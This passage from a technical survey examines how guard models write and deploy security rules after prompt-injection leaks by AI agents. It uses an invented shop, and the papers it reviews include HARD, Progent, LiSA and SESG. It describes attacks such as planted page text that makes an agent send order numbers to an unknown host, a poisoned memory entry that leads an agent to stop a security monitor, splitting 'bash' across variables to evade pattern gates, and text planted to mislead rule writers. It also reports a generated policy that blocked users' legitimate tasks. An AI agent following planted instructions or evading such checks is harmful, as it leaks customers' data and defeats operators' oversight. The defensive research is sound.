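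The notice should also limit further attempts. In the drug database test, the agent received a notice to keep asking until it got approval. This is sensible if only approval is missing, but after a suspected leak, each further attempt could give an outside observer another yes-or-no answer.

### Three blocks in the invented shop

In the invented shop, the agent read the supplier page in 240 tasks over 30 days. Six of those tasks leaked data to the unknown host. The shop has no record of any other traffic to that host.

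| Response | Leaks stopped | Effect on legitimate work | How a leak could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the supplier page for everyone | 6 | 234 tasks lose access to the page | Another page contains the same instructions |
| Block the unknown host for everyone | 6 | None known | The supplier page directs the agent to a new host |
| Require approval to read the page | Up to 6 | 234 tasks have to wait | Staff approve a read that leads to a leak |

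Blocking the page would interrupt 39 legitimate tasks for every leak it stopped. That might be acceptable for a day or two while the supplier repairs the page, if re-runs have confirmed that the page is the cause. It would be a poor permanent rule, especially since someone could plant text on a page to get it blocked. As far as the shop knows, blocking the host would interrupt no legitimate tasks, so the guard model should do that first. But the instructions would remain on the page, and an attacker could change the host name in them within minutes.

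Requiring staff approval to open the supplier page would put the check at the wrong moment. Staff would receive 240 requests, or 8 a day, all for the same familiar page. They couldn't tell from the requests which six led to leaks, so they would soon approve them all without looking.

Staff could judge the case much better when the agent tries to send something. A combination rule could hold a request if the agent has read an outside page, the request contains an order number, and the shop has not registered the destination to receive order numbers. In the 30 days, this rule would have produced six approval requests instead of 240, and each of the six would have shown an order number being sent to an unregistered address. The rule would also cover the next host the attacker chose.

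The condition about registered destinations matters because the agent may send the courier a request after reading the courier's tracking page. FORGE's three-condition policy would block that request, since the courier is an outside recipient, the page is untrusted and the order number is sensitive. The provenance policy would allow it if the courier's host were in the shop's records. But that policy also accepts addresses from the user's request, and a customer could paste an attacker's address into the chat, so the shop should accept only addresses from its own records.

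With the host blocked and the combination rule in place, the agent could keep reading the supplier page. The shop could reduce the remaining risk by borrowing a technique from FIDES and having a second model without tools read the page and pass on only the stock level and delivery date. A number and a date leave very little room for planted instructions, although a false stock figure would still reach the customer.

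## Writing a rule from a confirmed leak

After choosing a response to a leak, the guard model has to write a rule that the enforcement point can apply. The form of the rule affects who can review it, whether it gives the same result each time, and how much of it software can check before anyone turns it on. A plain-English rule can cover cases nobody listed, but a model has to interpret it. A pattern or typed condition is easier to check, but it covers only what its author specified.

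### Four forms of rule

| Form | Who can read it | Same answer twice? | What software can check in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose guidance | Anyone | Not always, because a model interprets it | Very little |
| Tool-and-pattern gate | People who know regular expressions | Yes | Format, running time and matches on recorded actions |
| Typed condition | Most staff, after a short explanation | Yes, if the recorded properties are the same | Names, types, contradictions and overlap with other rules |
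| Program code | Programmers | Usually, unless it calls a model or an outside service | Whether it runs and passes its tests |

A gate blocks calls to a particular tool when their arguments match a text pattern. A typed condition tests named properties, such as the recipient's host or the type of data, and the operator sets the possible values of each property beforehand. Cedar policies and the rules in *VEPA* use typed conditions. Because the properties and their values are fixed, software can reject a rule that refers to a property that doesn't exist.

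*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose memory holds short safety checks, written in prose, for each type of action, such as moving a file. When the agent proposes a similar action, one model retrieves the stored checks and revises, merges or adds to them. A second copy of the model then works through the checks, using a tool if it needs to look something up, and deletes any that are redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate work.

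With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no prompt injection succeeded on the team's own benchmark for operating-system agents, but the system blocked 4.4% of ordinary actions. EIA attacks, which use hidden page elements to make web agents leak user data, still succeeded 17% of the time on average. An operator would also struggle to track these rules, because the models can rewrite a check whenever a similar action comes up.

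A prose memory can also turn one mistaken report into a rule that affects many later actions. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, reduce this risk by counting the evidence for each rule. Users report verdicts they think were wrong, and a model turns the reports into general statements, for example that professionals in confidential roles may still share public information. The system records how many cases have supported each statement ($s$) and how many have contradicted it ($c$). Its confidence in the statement is

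$$\text{Conf} = Q_\delta(\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)).$$

A statement's confidence is a cautious estimate of how often it is right. If all accuracies were equally likely beforehand, the true accuracy is below the confidence with probability $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a statement with one supporting case and no contradictions has a confidence of 0.32, and one with ten supporting cases has 0.81, although both have been right every time. The guard model sees a statement only if its confidence is above a threshold, and the operator can set a higher threshold for statements that allow actions.

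In the invented shop, the rule "send no order numbers to any outside host" would have six supporting cases and 180 contradictions, giving it a confidence of about 0.02. The rule would stay inactive only if the shop had counted the courier requests as well as the leaks.

Some general rules are right in most cases but wrong in a few similar ones. When similar cases have received different verdicts, LiSA adds narrower rules. It gives the guard model these rules with their counts, even when the counts are low.

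Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on three benchmarks covering privacy and harmful agent behaviour. With accurate reports, LiSA reached an average F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.86 for AGrail and 0.82 for the same guard model with no memory. When they reversed the verdict in a fifth of the reports, LiSA fell to 0.92 and AGrail to 0.83. Without the confidence threshold, LiSA fell to 0.85, so the counting matters most when some reports are wrong. The errors in this test were random, but an attacker could raise the count by filing the same false report many times. The narrower rules have no threshold to stop even a single false report.

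Writing rules as program code goes back at least to *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). An operator writes the requirements in plain language, such as which hospital staff may see which databases. A model reads them along with the agent's input and log, plans the check step by step, and writes Python code that compares the request with the requirements. Software then runs the code, which allows or denies the action. The model may use only functions from a supplied list, because otherwise it tends to call functions that don't exist.

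The researchers compared checking actions with code to having the same model judge each action in prose. On 316 hospital requests, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time with code and 97.5% without. When it also had to name every off-limits database and column, the figures were 97.5% with code and 67.9% without. In one case, a nurse's request needed the diagnosis database, which nurses may not open. The model judging in prose added that database to the nurse's permitted list and allowed the request, whereas the code compared the databases needed with those permitted and refused it.

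These models are old, and newer ones may benefit less from code. With Llama 3.3, the newest model tested, code raised accuracy on the hospital requests only from 98.4% to 99.1%, but it raised accuracy on 200 web tasks from 80.5% to 93.0%.

Code can also fail to run. All of GPT-4's programs ran when it had the supplied functions and past examples, but without them only 90.8% ran at first and 93.7% after debugging. GuardAgent writes a new program for each action, so a faulty one affects a single verdict. A guard model that stored such a program as a rule would repeat the fault on every matching action, and it is hard to prove what a general program will do on every input. A typed condition is therefore better for most leaks, and code makes sense only when the available properties can't express the rule.

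### The invented shop's rule in two forms

Suppose the guard model wants to stop the agent from sending order numbers to the unknown host. As a tool-and-pattern gate, the rule could look like this:

```
{
  "toolName": ["web_fetch"],
  "paramPatterns": {
    "url": "^https://unknown-host\\.example/.*[0-9]{8}"
  },
  "message": "This address needs staff approval."
}
```

The enforcement point would block any web request to that host whose URL contained eight digits in a row. This rule would have stopped all six leaks without blocking any of the 180 courier requests. But it would miss an order number written with a space, and it would stop working once the attacker moved to another host.

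The guard model could instead write the combination rule from the previous section as a typed condition:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Hold}(a) \leftarrow{} & \text{WebRequest}(a) \wedge \text{AfterOutsidePage}(a) \\
& \wedge \text{Carries}(a, \text{order number}) \\
& \wedge \text{Host}(a) \notin \text{Registered}(\text{order number}).
\end{aligned}
$$

The enforcement point holds a web request $a$ for staff if all four conditions are true. On the recorded traffic, the rule gives the same result as the gate, but it doesn't name a particular host. When the shop hires a second courier, staff can add it to the register without editing the rule.

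The typed version depends on a separate detector to fill in the properties correctly. If the detector doesn't recognise an encoded order number, the rule won't hold the request. But staff can correct every rule that uses the detector by fixing it once, whereas a flawed pattern may be repeated in dozens of separate gates.

### How HARD learns from failed runs

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li et al., 2026) describes HARD, a system that writes both prose guidance and tool-and-pattern gates. It learns in rounds from test attacks, not from live leaks. The test environment records everything the agent does, and a grading model explains what went wrong, so HARD starts with clearer evidence than a guard model usually has after a real leak.

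Each round begins with a set of attacks on the agent. The grading model picks out the runs in which the attack succeeded, and a router model decides which component should handle each one. If the failure involved a specific dangerous call that a pattern could recognise, the router sends it to the gate writer. If preventing the failure requires judgement about intent or authority, the router sends it to the policy writer, which maintains the prose instructions that the agent reads. The router also sends cases to the policy writer when its confidence in a gate is below 0.55, because a poor pattern could block a lot of ordinary work.

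The gate writer first finds the call that did the damage. This is often not the last call, since agents tend to check their work or clean up afterwards. The gate writer then identifies the dangerous operand, which is the part of the arguments that makes the call harmful. In one published run, a user asked the agent to prepare for a stress test, and a poisoned memory entry contained an instruction to switch off a security monitor first. The agent searched its memory, listed some files and then ran a command to stop the monitor. The dangerous operand is the part of that command that stops the monitor. A rule against running any command would also have blocked the stress test.

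If no call carried the harm, the gate writer is supposed to report this and write no rule. Otherwise, it writes only the new rules that the failures require. Existing gates stay in force, so an update can't remove any of them, whether good or bad. The policy writer instead returns a complete new list each time and tries to merge related cases into a few general principles, so it can lose or weaken an earlier rule by mistake.

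HARD's stated aim is to change as little as possible. If $H_t$ is the current set of defences and $\mathcal{F}_t$ the set of failures, the system looks for a new set $H'$ that solves

$$\min_{H'} \Delta(H_t,H') \quad \text{subject to } H' \text{ resolving } \mathcal{F}_t,$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the change. The published algorithm has no step that measures $\Delta$ or rejects a large change, though. Keeping changes small depends on the models following their prompts.

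### What HARD's rules stopped

Ruan and colleagues tested HARD on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with GLM-5.2 as router and rule writer. They developed the defences on about half of the attacks in each of four categories and tested them on the rest. In direct injection, the malicious request comes from the user. In indirect injection, it appears in something the agent reads, as in the invented shop. Attacks in the other two categories plant instructions in the agent's memory or its skill files. The table shows the attack success rates.

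| Defence | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Poisoned memory | Poisoned skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None added | 66.3% | 20.5% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| Pattern gates | 53.0% | 19.2% | 30.8% | 45.7% |
| Prose policy | 16.9% | 1.3% | 32.7% | 12.3% |
| Both | 12.1% | 1.3% | 13.9% | 7.4% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for the combined defence. Its introduction and results section report 15.4% for direct injection, 1.0% for indirect injection, 6.7% for poisoned memory and 10.2% for poisoned skills. The results section describes the figures as averages of four runs, while the appendix describes a single evaluation pass, so the two sets may come from different runs. Both show a large improvement over no added defence, but it is unclear whether adding gates to the prose policy gives a benefit of 4.8 percentage points against direct injection or only 1.5.

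Gates made little difference to indirect injection, lowering its success rate from 20.5% to 19.2%, or one more attack stopped out of 78. The prose policy stopped nearly all of these attacks, but it also made the agent worse at the user's own tasks. The agent's average score on those tasks while under attack fell from 24.2% to 6.7% with the policy alone, and to 17.8% with both defences.

In one case that helps explain the difference, a user asked the agent to list programs that run with administrator rights, which can help an attacker take over a computer. The gate writer produced a pattern that matched the search command and blocked it. The prose policy had an exception for authorised security work, and the agent let the request through because the user had called it an audit, although nobody had checked whether the user was authorised.

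In another case, a user asked for a software package that would secretly collect cloud passwords and give itself more access. The new gate looked for a credential name and a suspicious keyword on the same line, but the agent wrote them on different lines. The prose policy described the harmful purpose, and the agent refused.

Gates did especially badly against attackers who spread a request over several turns. In one attack, the user had the agent store "ba" and "sh" as separate variables and later combine them to run the command shell bash. None of the 18 gates matched, because the word "bash" never appeared in the command. Over five rounds against such attacks, the version of HARD with gates alone grew from no rules to 97. The success rate of the attacks used for development fell from 36.6% to 23.2%, but on the held-out attacks it fell only from 28.9% to 26.5%, or about two attacks out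 of 83. Most of the new rules were apparently fitted to the details of particular attacks.

These gradual attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against the prose policy alone, compared with 12.1% against the combination. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the gates handled cases from which the policy writer could have learned a more general principle. A guard model that writes a narrow rule for an urgent leak should therefore keep the case as evidence for a broader rule later.

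### When the rules stop the user's task

In a further test on poisoned memory, the results depended heavily on which model wrote the rules. The researchers ran five rounds with each of four models as the rule writer and kept the agent and the grading model the same.

| Rule writer | Ordinary tasks, no attack | Attack success | User's tasks during an attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No new rules | 88.1% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
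| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.2% | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96.4% | 13.5% | 74.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.7% | 13.9% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 20.3% | 7.2% |

With GPT-5.5 as the rule writer, attacks became much less successful and the agent still completed 94.9% of ordinary tasks. But when an attack was present, the agent's score on the user's legitimate task fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. An operator who looked only at the first two results would miss this drop and probably approve the rules.

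The ordinary tasks didn't reveal this problem because they contained no attacks, and there were only 25 of them. The paper doesn't include the rules that GPT-5.5 wrote, but a rule such as "stop work if memory contains a suspicious instruction" would produce this pattern. It would rarely affect a clean task, but it would let an attacker stop the agent by planting suspicious text.

HARD's experiments also gave the rule writers no feedback that would help them correct the mistake. Its general method counts a run as a failure if the user's task suffers, but the experiments counted only successful attacks. As a result, when a rule blocked an attack along with the whole task, the run never went back to the rule writers. A guard model needs both kinds of failure as feedback, and its tests should include tasks where the agent can ignore a planted instruction and still do the work. In the invented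 shop, for example, the agent should be able to read the supplier page, report the stock level to the customer and send nothing to the unknown host.

### Planted text in the rule writer's input

When a guard model writes a rule after a leak, some of the evidence it needs comes from the attacker. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, accept that rules sometimes have to change during a task, but warn that outside text can then influence the update. Their example is Progent, where an attacker can plant instructions in a tool result aimed at the model revising the rules rather than at the agent.

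In the invented shop, an attacker could add a note to the supplier page claiming that the unknown host belongs to the courier's new tracking service. A guard model that read the page during its investigation might rely on the note and register the host to receive order numbers. The attacker could also try to make a rule too strict, using only misleading evidence and no planted instructions. If the leaked requests included the courier's name, a model searching them for common features might write a pattern that also blocked the courier.

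HARD's stress-test example shows how an attacker's reasoning can reach the policy writer. The agent explains in its own words that it has to pause the security monitor because a testing procedure requires it. The attacker invented that procedure, but the policy writer reads the agent's explanation as part of the failed run. Ruan and colleagues assume that attackers can't change the deployed defences, and they didn't test whether planted text could mislead the models that write them.

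Xiang and colleagues propose that software turn the agent's activity into a record with fixed fields, which the model would read instead of raw text. For the invented shop, the record might show that the agent read PAGE_1 and then sent an order number to HOST_1, which the shop had not registered, and that this happened six times with no legitimate requests to the same host. The record should use placeholders because an attacker can put words into a web address. The software would insert the real host name after the model had written the rule.

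A fixed rule format limits the damage if the evidence is still misleading. The model could choose from lists of tools, data types, destinations and responses, and software would reject anything else. The format should have no free-text field that another model will read later. In HARD, for example, gates include a written explanation and the rule writers receive the current defences in every round, so a misleading phrase could carry over to the next round.

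The rule writer should also have no tools, so that it can't open the attacker's page, send data out or switch on its own rule. If an attacker misleads it, the immediate result is only a bad draft. A second model can review that draft, but it too should see only the structured record and the proposed change. Otherwise the same planted text could mislead both models.

Xiang and colleagues also suggest having a model write a small program to check the data a source returns. In their example, a user wants a company's quarterly revenue from a web page, and the program accepts only a number from the right cell of the right table. In the invented shop, a program like this, instead of a second model, could read the stock level from the supplier page.

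Their paper is a position paper and doesn't test these remedies. They accept that a system can't fully guarantee security when a model makes the security decisions, and they aim instead to make attacks harder. Existing benchmarks may make rule updates look safer than they are. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require changing the plan or rules, and its attacks don't adapt to the defence.

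Structured evidence also has a drawback. A record with fixed fields may leave out why a request was harmful, and a model needs that reason to write a general prose principle. The record suits typed conditions better, because the rule can test the same fields. This is another reason to prefer a typed condition for the shop's leak.

### Retraining the guard model instead

An operator can also respond to a new threat by retraining the guard model on examples of it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a system that has done this at the security company Sangfor since April 2026. Its guard is a small model (1.7 billion parameters) that screens conversations for harmful requests and answers.

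Staff first confirm that a new threat has got past the guard. They collect at least 30 examples and describe the failure, which takes about two hours. Other models then write around 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new harmful topic, the harmless examples cover the same topic, so the guard can't learn to block every mention of it. Producing the examples takes about five hours, checking and selecting them takes three, and training takes six. The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the guard needs a second stage of training. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

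SESG selects training examples based on the current guard's mistakes. It keeps every example that the guard gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones, so that the new training doesn't overcorrect. Before one round, the guard wrongly blocked about 67% of harmless role-play requests. Before another, it caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling. The F1 score for the gambling requests rose from 0.52 to 0.99. A new version can replace the old one only if it scores at least 0.95 on the new threat and loses no more than 0.05 on any earlier one.

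SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. Staff took over the other after SESG failed twice to fix it. It was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples. All the threats were harmful conversations rather than data leaks, and SESG handles only single requests or single exchanges, so the results don't show how well retraining would stop an agent from leaking data through a series of tool calls.

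Retraining works better against attacks that keep changing their wording, such as requests disguised as classical Chinese poetry or mathematics, because no short list of patterns could cover them. A stored rule is better for a fixed fact, such as which hosts may receive order numbers, and is easier to inspect and remove. An operator can return to an earlier version of a retrained guard, but can't remove one learned lesson and keep the rest.

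The invented shop has only six examples of its leak, and SESG requires 30. The shop could wait for more leaks or write artificial examples, but a rule about registered hosts would already cover all six. Retraining might become worthwhile if the attacker began to disguise order numbers in ways the shop's detector couldn't recognise.

Sangfor could have automated the first step too, but Ming and colleagues kept human confirmation because without it, an attacker could feed the guard misleading traffic to learn from.

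## Which rules can take effect without a person's approval

In the invented shop, the guard model could write a rule blocking the unknown host within seconds of confirming the leak. If staff must approve the rule first, the agent may send out more order numbers before anyone reads the request. But a rule that takes effect without review might block the courier's traffic or allow an attacker's host to receive order numbers. The second mistake is worse because it lets data out. The main test for an automatic rule is therefore whether it only narrows what the agent may do.

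### Comparing the old policy with the new one

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that applies this test in software. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. If $A(P)$ is the set of all calls that a policy $P$ allows, then a new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

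$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

If the new policy allows even one call that the old policy blocked, the update is an expansion, however many other calls it removes.

Nobody can list every possible call, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool $t$, the solver looks for arguments $v$ that the new policy would allow and the old one would not:

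$$\exists v:\; t(v) \in A(P') \;\wedge\; t(v) \notin A(P).$$

If no such arguments exist for any tool, the update is a narrowing. The comparison includes arguments the agent has never used, and it does not use a language model.

Suppose the invented shop's policy has two rules:

1. Allow web requests to the courier's host and the supplier's host.
2. Allow email to any address at the shop.

The guard model proposes limiting the second rule to the support team's address. This narrows the policy, because the old one already allowed email to that address. If the same update also added a stock-checking site to the first rule, the agent would lose almost all its email permissions and gain just one host, but the solver would still find a request to the stock site that the old policy blocked. The whole update would then have to wait for approval, including the harmless limit on email. The guard model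 can avoid delaying the email limit by submitting each change separately.

Adding a rule that forbids calls never allows new ones, but loosening such a rule usually does. If the guard model forbids all web requests that contain order numbers, the courier's requests will fail. An exception for the courier would allow calls that the current policy blocks, so it counts as an expansion. The guard model can therefore impose a mistaken block immediately, but a person has to approve the correction.

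Redaction doesn't quite fit the definition because Progent's rules allow or forbid a call, whereas redaction changes it, and the changed call may do more than the original. If software deletes the order number from a request to cancel one order, a badly designed tool might cancel all of that customer's orders. The enforcement point should therefore replace values with placeholders instead of deleting them, and check the redacted call against the policy before sending it.

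### How Progent handles updates

A language model writes Progent's first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It doesn't see the tool's result at this stage, so text planted there can't influence the decision. If so, a model reads the result and writes a new policy, and the solver classifies the change as a narrowing or an expansion. Progent applies narrowings automatically and passes expansions to an approver. The operator can set the approver to refuse every expansion, accept every expansion, apply a fixed rule for each tool, or ask a person.

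In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The next policy adds the tools for this task, and it needs approval because it expands what the agent can do. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and a further update limits messages to that name. This update takes effect immediately because it narrows what the agent can do.

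One of the recent messages contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. If these instructions fool the model that updates the policy, it will add permission to send email. The solver will classify this as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. It partly protects against text planted in a rule writer's input, because an attacker who misleads the model can't get a new permission without a person's approval. But that person may approve carelessly. The attacker can also mislead the model into narrowing the rules in a harmful way, and Progent would apply that change automatically.

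### What the tests of Progent measured

Shi and colleagues compared several settings on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Setting | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| No added defence | None | None | 39.9% |
| First policy only | None | None | 2.5% |
| Accept every expansion | Automatic | Automatic | 1.0% |
| Refuse every expansion | Automatic | Refused | Below 1.0% |
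| Human review | Automatic | A person decides | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from the first policy, which the model wrote before the agent had read any outside text. The paper's headline result of 1.0% comes from a setting in which Progent accepted every expansion, to represent a user who approves everything. Because the approval step blocked nothing, the result shows that GPT-4o rarely proposed a harmful permission, but it provides little evidence of how well approval works.

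The 0% result also needs some caution, because a busy employee might do worse than the reviewer the researchers assumed. They assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would spot an attacker's address. This reviewer also checked the first policy.

Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few requests to read. A company that also restricted reading would probably see a larger share, because the researchers had already allowed most harmless reading tools for every task.

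On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of attacks, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, again while accepting every expansion. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules that the researchers wrote by hand, knowing which tools to trust, lowered the rate to 0%.

The team also tried three ways of planting text aimed at the model that updates the policy. Even when updates were accepted automatically, attacks succeeded only slightly more often. This is encouraging, but three methods are a small sample of what attackers might try. The defence also makes less difference with newer agents. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

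The largest gap in Progent's protection against leaks is the agent's reply to the user. Progent checks tool calls but not text output, so none of these results show that it would stop an agent from telling one customer another customer's phone number.

### Why a narrowing can still do harm

A policy that allows nothing narrows every other policy, so Progent would apply it automatically, and the agent could no longer do any work. Less extreme rules pass the same test, such as "send no order numbers to any outside host" in the invented shop, even though that rule would stop the courier's traffic. An agent that loses one route may also use a worse one that the policy already allows, for example by emailing the order numbers to the courier's general inbox.

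Blocking even a rare action can do serious harm. If the invented shop's agent sends the payment company one or two fraud warnings a month, a rule that blocked them would barely change the total number of requests, but a thief could keep using stolen cards. Other rules could prevent staff from seeing evidence of the harm those rules cause. A broad limit on email might stop alerts to staff, and a block on the log's storage host would prevent new entries.

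To prevent this, the operator can list the protected actions that no generated rule may stop. If $S$ is the set of these actions, a new policy has to satisfy

$$S \subseteq A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

The right-hand part means that the policy adds no permissions, and the left-hand part means that it keeps every protected action. The solver that compares policies can check both. $S$ might contain alerts to staff, requests for approval, and the call that cancels a stolen access key. The operator should define each action with a fixed recipient and a fixed form. If $S$ included every email to the payment company, the guard model could not block one that leaked data.

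Progent's standing rules, which the paper calls generic policies, offer a way to do this. Progent checks them before the generated policy and follows whatever they explicitly allow or forbid, so an explicit permission to send alerts would survive any generated block. But the same priority can also override blocks the operator wants. In the AgentDojo tests, the generic policies explicitly allowed non-sensitive reading tools for every task. If the invented shop did this for its web fetcher, a generated block on the supplier page would have no effect. An operator who wants the guard model to be able to block sources should leave ordinary reading permissions out of the standing rules.

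Operators also need to state their prohibitions explicitly. If the standing rules neither allow nor forbid a call, Progent leaves the decision to the generated policy. A company that never wants an agent to send out passwords therefore needs a standing rule that forbids it, because the generated policy could otherwise allow it.

The guard model's records need stronger protection than permissions alone. The enforcement point should write the log itself, over a connection exempt from generated rules, so that neither the agent nor the guard model can change or stop it. The log should record even a rule that blocks everything else.

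### Further tests for an automatic rule

An automatic rule should affect little legitimate work. Software can estimate the effect by applying the rule to recorded actions, but a percentage of all traffic can hide serious harm to a small partner. Suppose a packaging firm accounts for 60 of the invented shop's 12,000 monthly requests. A rule that blocked the firm would affect only 0.5% of requests but stop every packaging order. The shop should set a limit for each partner and each kind of task, as well as one for all traffic. It should also add up the effects of all active automatic rules, since ten rules that each stop 0.5% of requests could together stop 5%.

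Holding a request is a better automatic response than refusing or redacting it, provided that staff can look at held requests in time, because a mistaken hold is easier to undo. Staff can release a held request later with nothing missing. If the enforcement point refuses the request, the agent may have to start the task again. Once a redacted email has been sent, nobody can restore the missing text in the recipient's copy. For the same reason, quarantining a memory entry is safer than deleting it.

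An end date on a block limits the harm from a mistake that nobody notices, but removing an expired block allows calls that the current policy forbids, so Progent's comparison would classify the removal as an expansion. The simplest solution is to fix the end date when the block takes effect and have software compare the policy after expiry with the last one a person approved. The guard model shouldn't be able to change the end date to an earlier one, because planted text could cause it to lift the block. The end date also needs to leave time for a review. If the invented shop's block on the unknown host ended over a weekend, the leaks could resume before staff returned.

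The format of a rule determines whether software can apply any of these tests. A solver can compare typed conditions and many text patterns, but it can't prove that a paragraph of advice to the agent is a narrowing. The solver may also fail on some complex patterns or take too long to compare them. When it gives no clear answer, software should treat the update as an expansion.

### Rules that an outsider provokes

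An outsider who can't get the guard model to permit a leak may still get it to block something useful. The outsider could cause false alarms about a legitimate partner, prompting the guard model to write a rule against that partner. The main test wouldn't catch this rule because it narrows what is allowed.

Researchers studied this problem two decades ago in systems that wrote rules against computer worms. Worms spread too fast for people to analyse each one, so these systems looked for byte patterns that recurred in suspicious traffic and turned them into signatures, which a network filter could use to block matching traffic. Chung and Mok (2006) showed in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* that an attacker could make such a system block the legitimate traffic of the network it protected.

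In *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, Chung and Mok (2007) argue that it isn't enough to compare each new signature with a recording of normal traffic and reject it if it matches too much. They analysed two attacks that this check can't stop and tested them on two signature generators, Polygraph and Hamsa. The resulting signatures would have blocked 10% to 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google. Those percentages don't carry over to a guard model that works from confirmed leaks, because it has better evidence than the generators had. But in both settings, a recording can't include legitimate traffic that hasn't happened yet. If the invented shop hires a second courier tomorrow, checking a rule against the last 30 days of requests won't show whether it blocks the new courier.

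Better algorithms can't remove the problem entirely. *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves lower bounds on the number of mistakes an attacker can force. In the paper's model, the true signature consists of $n$ patterns that all appear in the malicious traffic. For each one, the attacker creates decoys so the learning system has to choose among $r$ patterns that look equally likely, which gives $r^n$ possible signatures. The system classifies one sample at a time and then receives the correct answer.

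The attacker can force any deterministic system to make at least

$$n \log_2 r$$

mistakes. With four true patterns and eight candidates for each, there are 4,096 possible signatures and at least 12 mistakes. The attacker can keep choosing samples for which either answer leaves about half of the possible signatures in play, and 4,096 halves to one in 12 steps. A system that makes random choices can halve this minimum on average but can't escape it. The result holds even if every sample has the correct label, so confirming each leak carefully doesn't solve the problem.

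The minimum number of mistakes rises sharply if the system may make only one kind. In the same example, a system that must never block legitimate traffic can be made to miss 28 attacks, while one that must never miss an attack can be made to block legitimate traffic 4,095 times. The second number is much higher because legitimate samples reveal much less about the signature than malicious ones, which contain all the true patterns. An operator who tells a guard model to stop every possible leak, however much normal work it blocks, may therefore make it much easier to manipulate.

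These results describe the worst case, in which the attacker knows how the system learns and can create convincing decoys. The system eventually finds the right signature because, in the model, the signature never changes. A real attacker could change the attack and start the process again.

Venkataraman and colleagues also show when the limits become weaker. Suppose only a fraction $d$ of the true patterns ever appear together in normal traffic. For one common class of algorithms, the proven minimum is then

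$$\log_{1/d} r.$$

If only two of the four patterns appear together in normal traffic, $d$ is 0.5 and the minimum falls from 12 mistakes to three. A rule is easier to learn safely when malicious traffic has little in common with legitimate traffic. In the invented shop, the unknown host has no known legitimate traffic, but 180 legitimate requests contain an order number, so a block on the host is much better suited to automatic use than a general pattern for order numbers.

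Venkataraman and colleagues write that the proofs apply to systems that learn from properties an attacker can manipulate. A guard model can avoid much of the problem by relying on facts that outsiders can't change. An attacker can write anything in a customer chat or a web page but can't edit the invented shop's register of partners. The shop could let the guard model block unregistered hosts automatically but require a person's approval to block a registered one. False alarms about the courier would then lead to a request for review, and deliveries would continue in the meantime.

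The guard model should also count independent evidence rather than alarms, so six alarms from one customer's account should count as one report. One person can still open several accounts, so the shop could also limit how many automatic rules may take effect in a day. Any rules beyond that limit would wait for staff approval. A sudden run of proposed rules would also be a reason to investigate.

Nemean, another research system from the worm era, left deployment decisions to people. *An Architecture for Generating Semantics-Aware Signatures*, by Yegneswaran, Giffin and colleagues, describes how it writes signatures from traffic to unused internet addresses, where nobody has a legitimate reason to connect. Its web signatures produced no false alarms on recorded traffic from the researchers' department, but the team still wanted a person to check each signature for signs of deliberately polluted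 data.

The worm Welchia shows what such a review can catch. Its attack began with an ordinary request for a website's front page, and Nemean wrote a signature for that step too. On its own, that signature would have matched ordinary visitors, so the operator had to exempt it and keep the signatures for the later, harmful steps. In the invented shop, a visit to the supplier page is a similar, usually harmless first step.

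### Automatic rules in Google Cloud Armor

Google already lets customers deploy generated rules without approving each one, though these rules target floods of requests rather than data leaks. Google Cloud Armor filters traffic to websites and other online services. Its Adaptive Protection feature spends at least an hour learning each service's normal traffic, then looks for floods that could overload it. When it detects a likely attack, it writes a rule based on properties such as the sender's address, region and browser.

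According to Google Cloud's *Automatically deploy Adaptive Protection suggested rules*, a generated rule takes effect automatically only if it meets all of these conditions, whose default values the customer can change:

- The load on the attacked service is above 0.8.
- The system's confidence that an attack is happening is above 0.5.
- The rule would affect less than 1% of normal traffic, both to the attacked service and to all services under the same security policy.

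A sample alert in Google Cloud's documentation has a confidence of 0.72. Its suggested rule would catch 95% of the attack traffic and 0.1% of the normal traffic, so it would take effect once the load exceeded 0.8. In another example, a rule based only on the referring website would catch 60% of an attack and 1% of normal traffic. It would fail the default test, which requires a rule to catch less than 1% of normal traffic.

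After a default expiry time of 7,200 seconds (two hours), Cloud Armor stops applying the rule's action to an attacker it has already identified. The rule keeps operating on new requests, so it still protects against other attackers.

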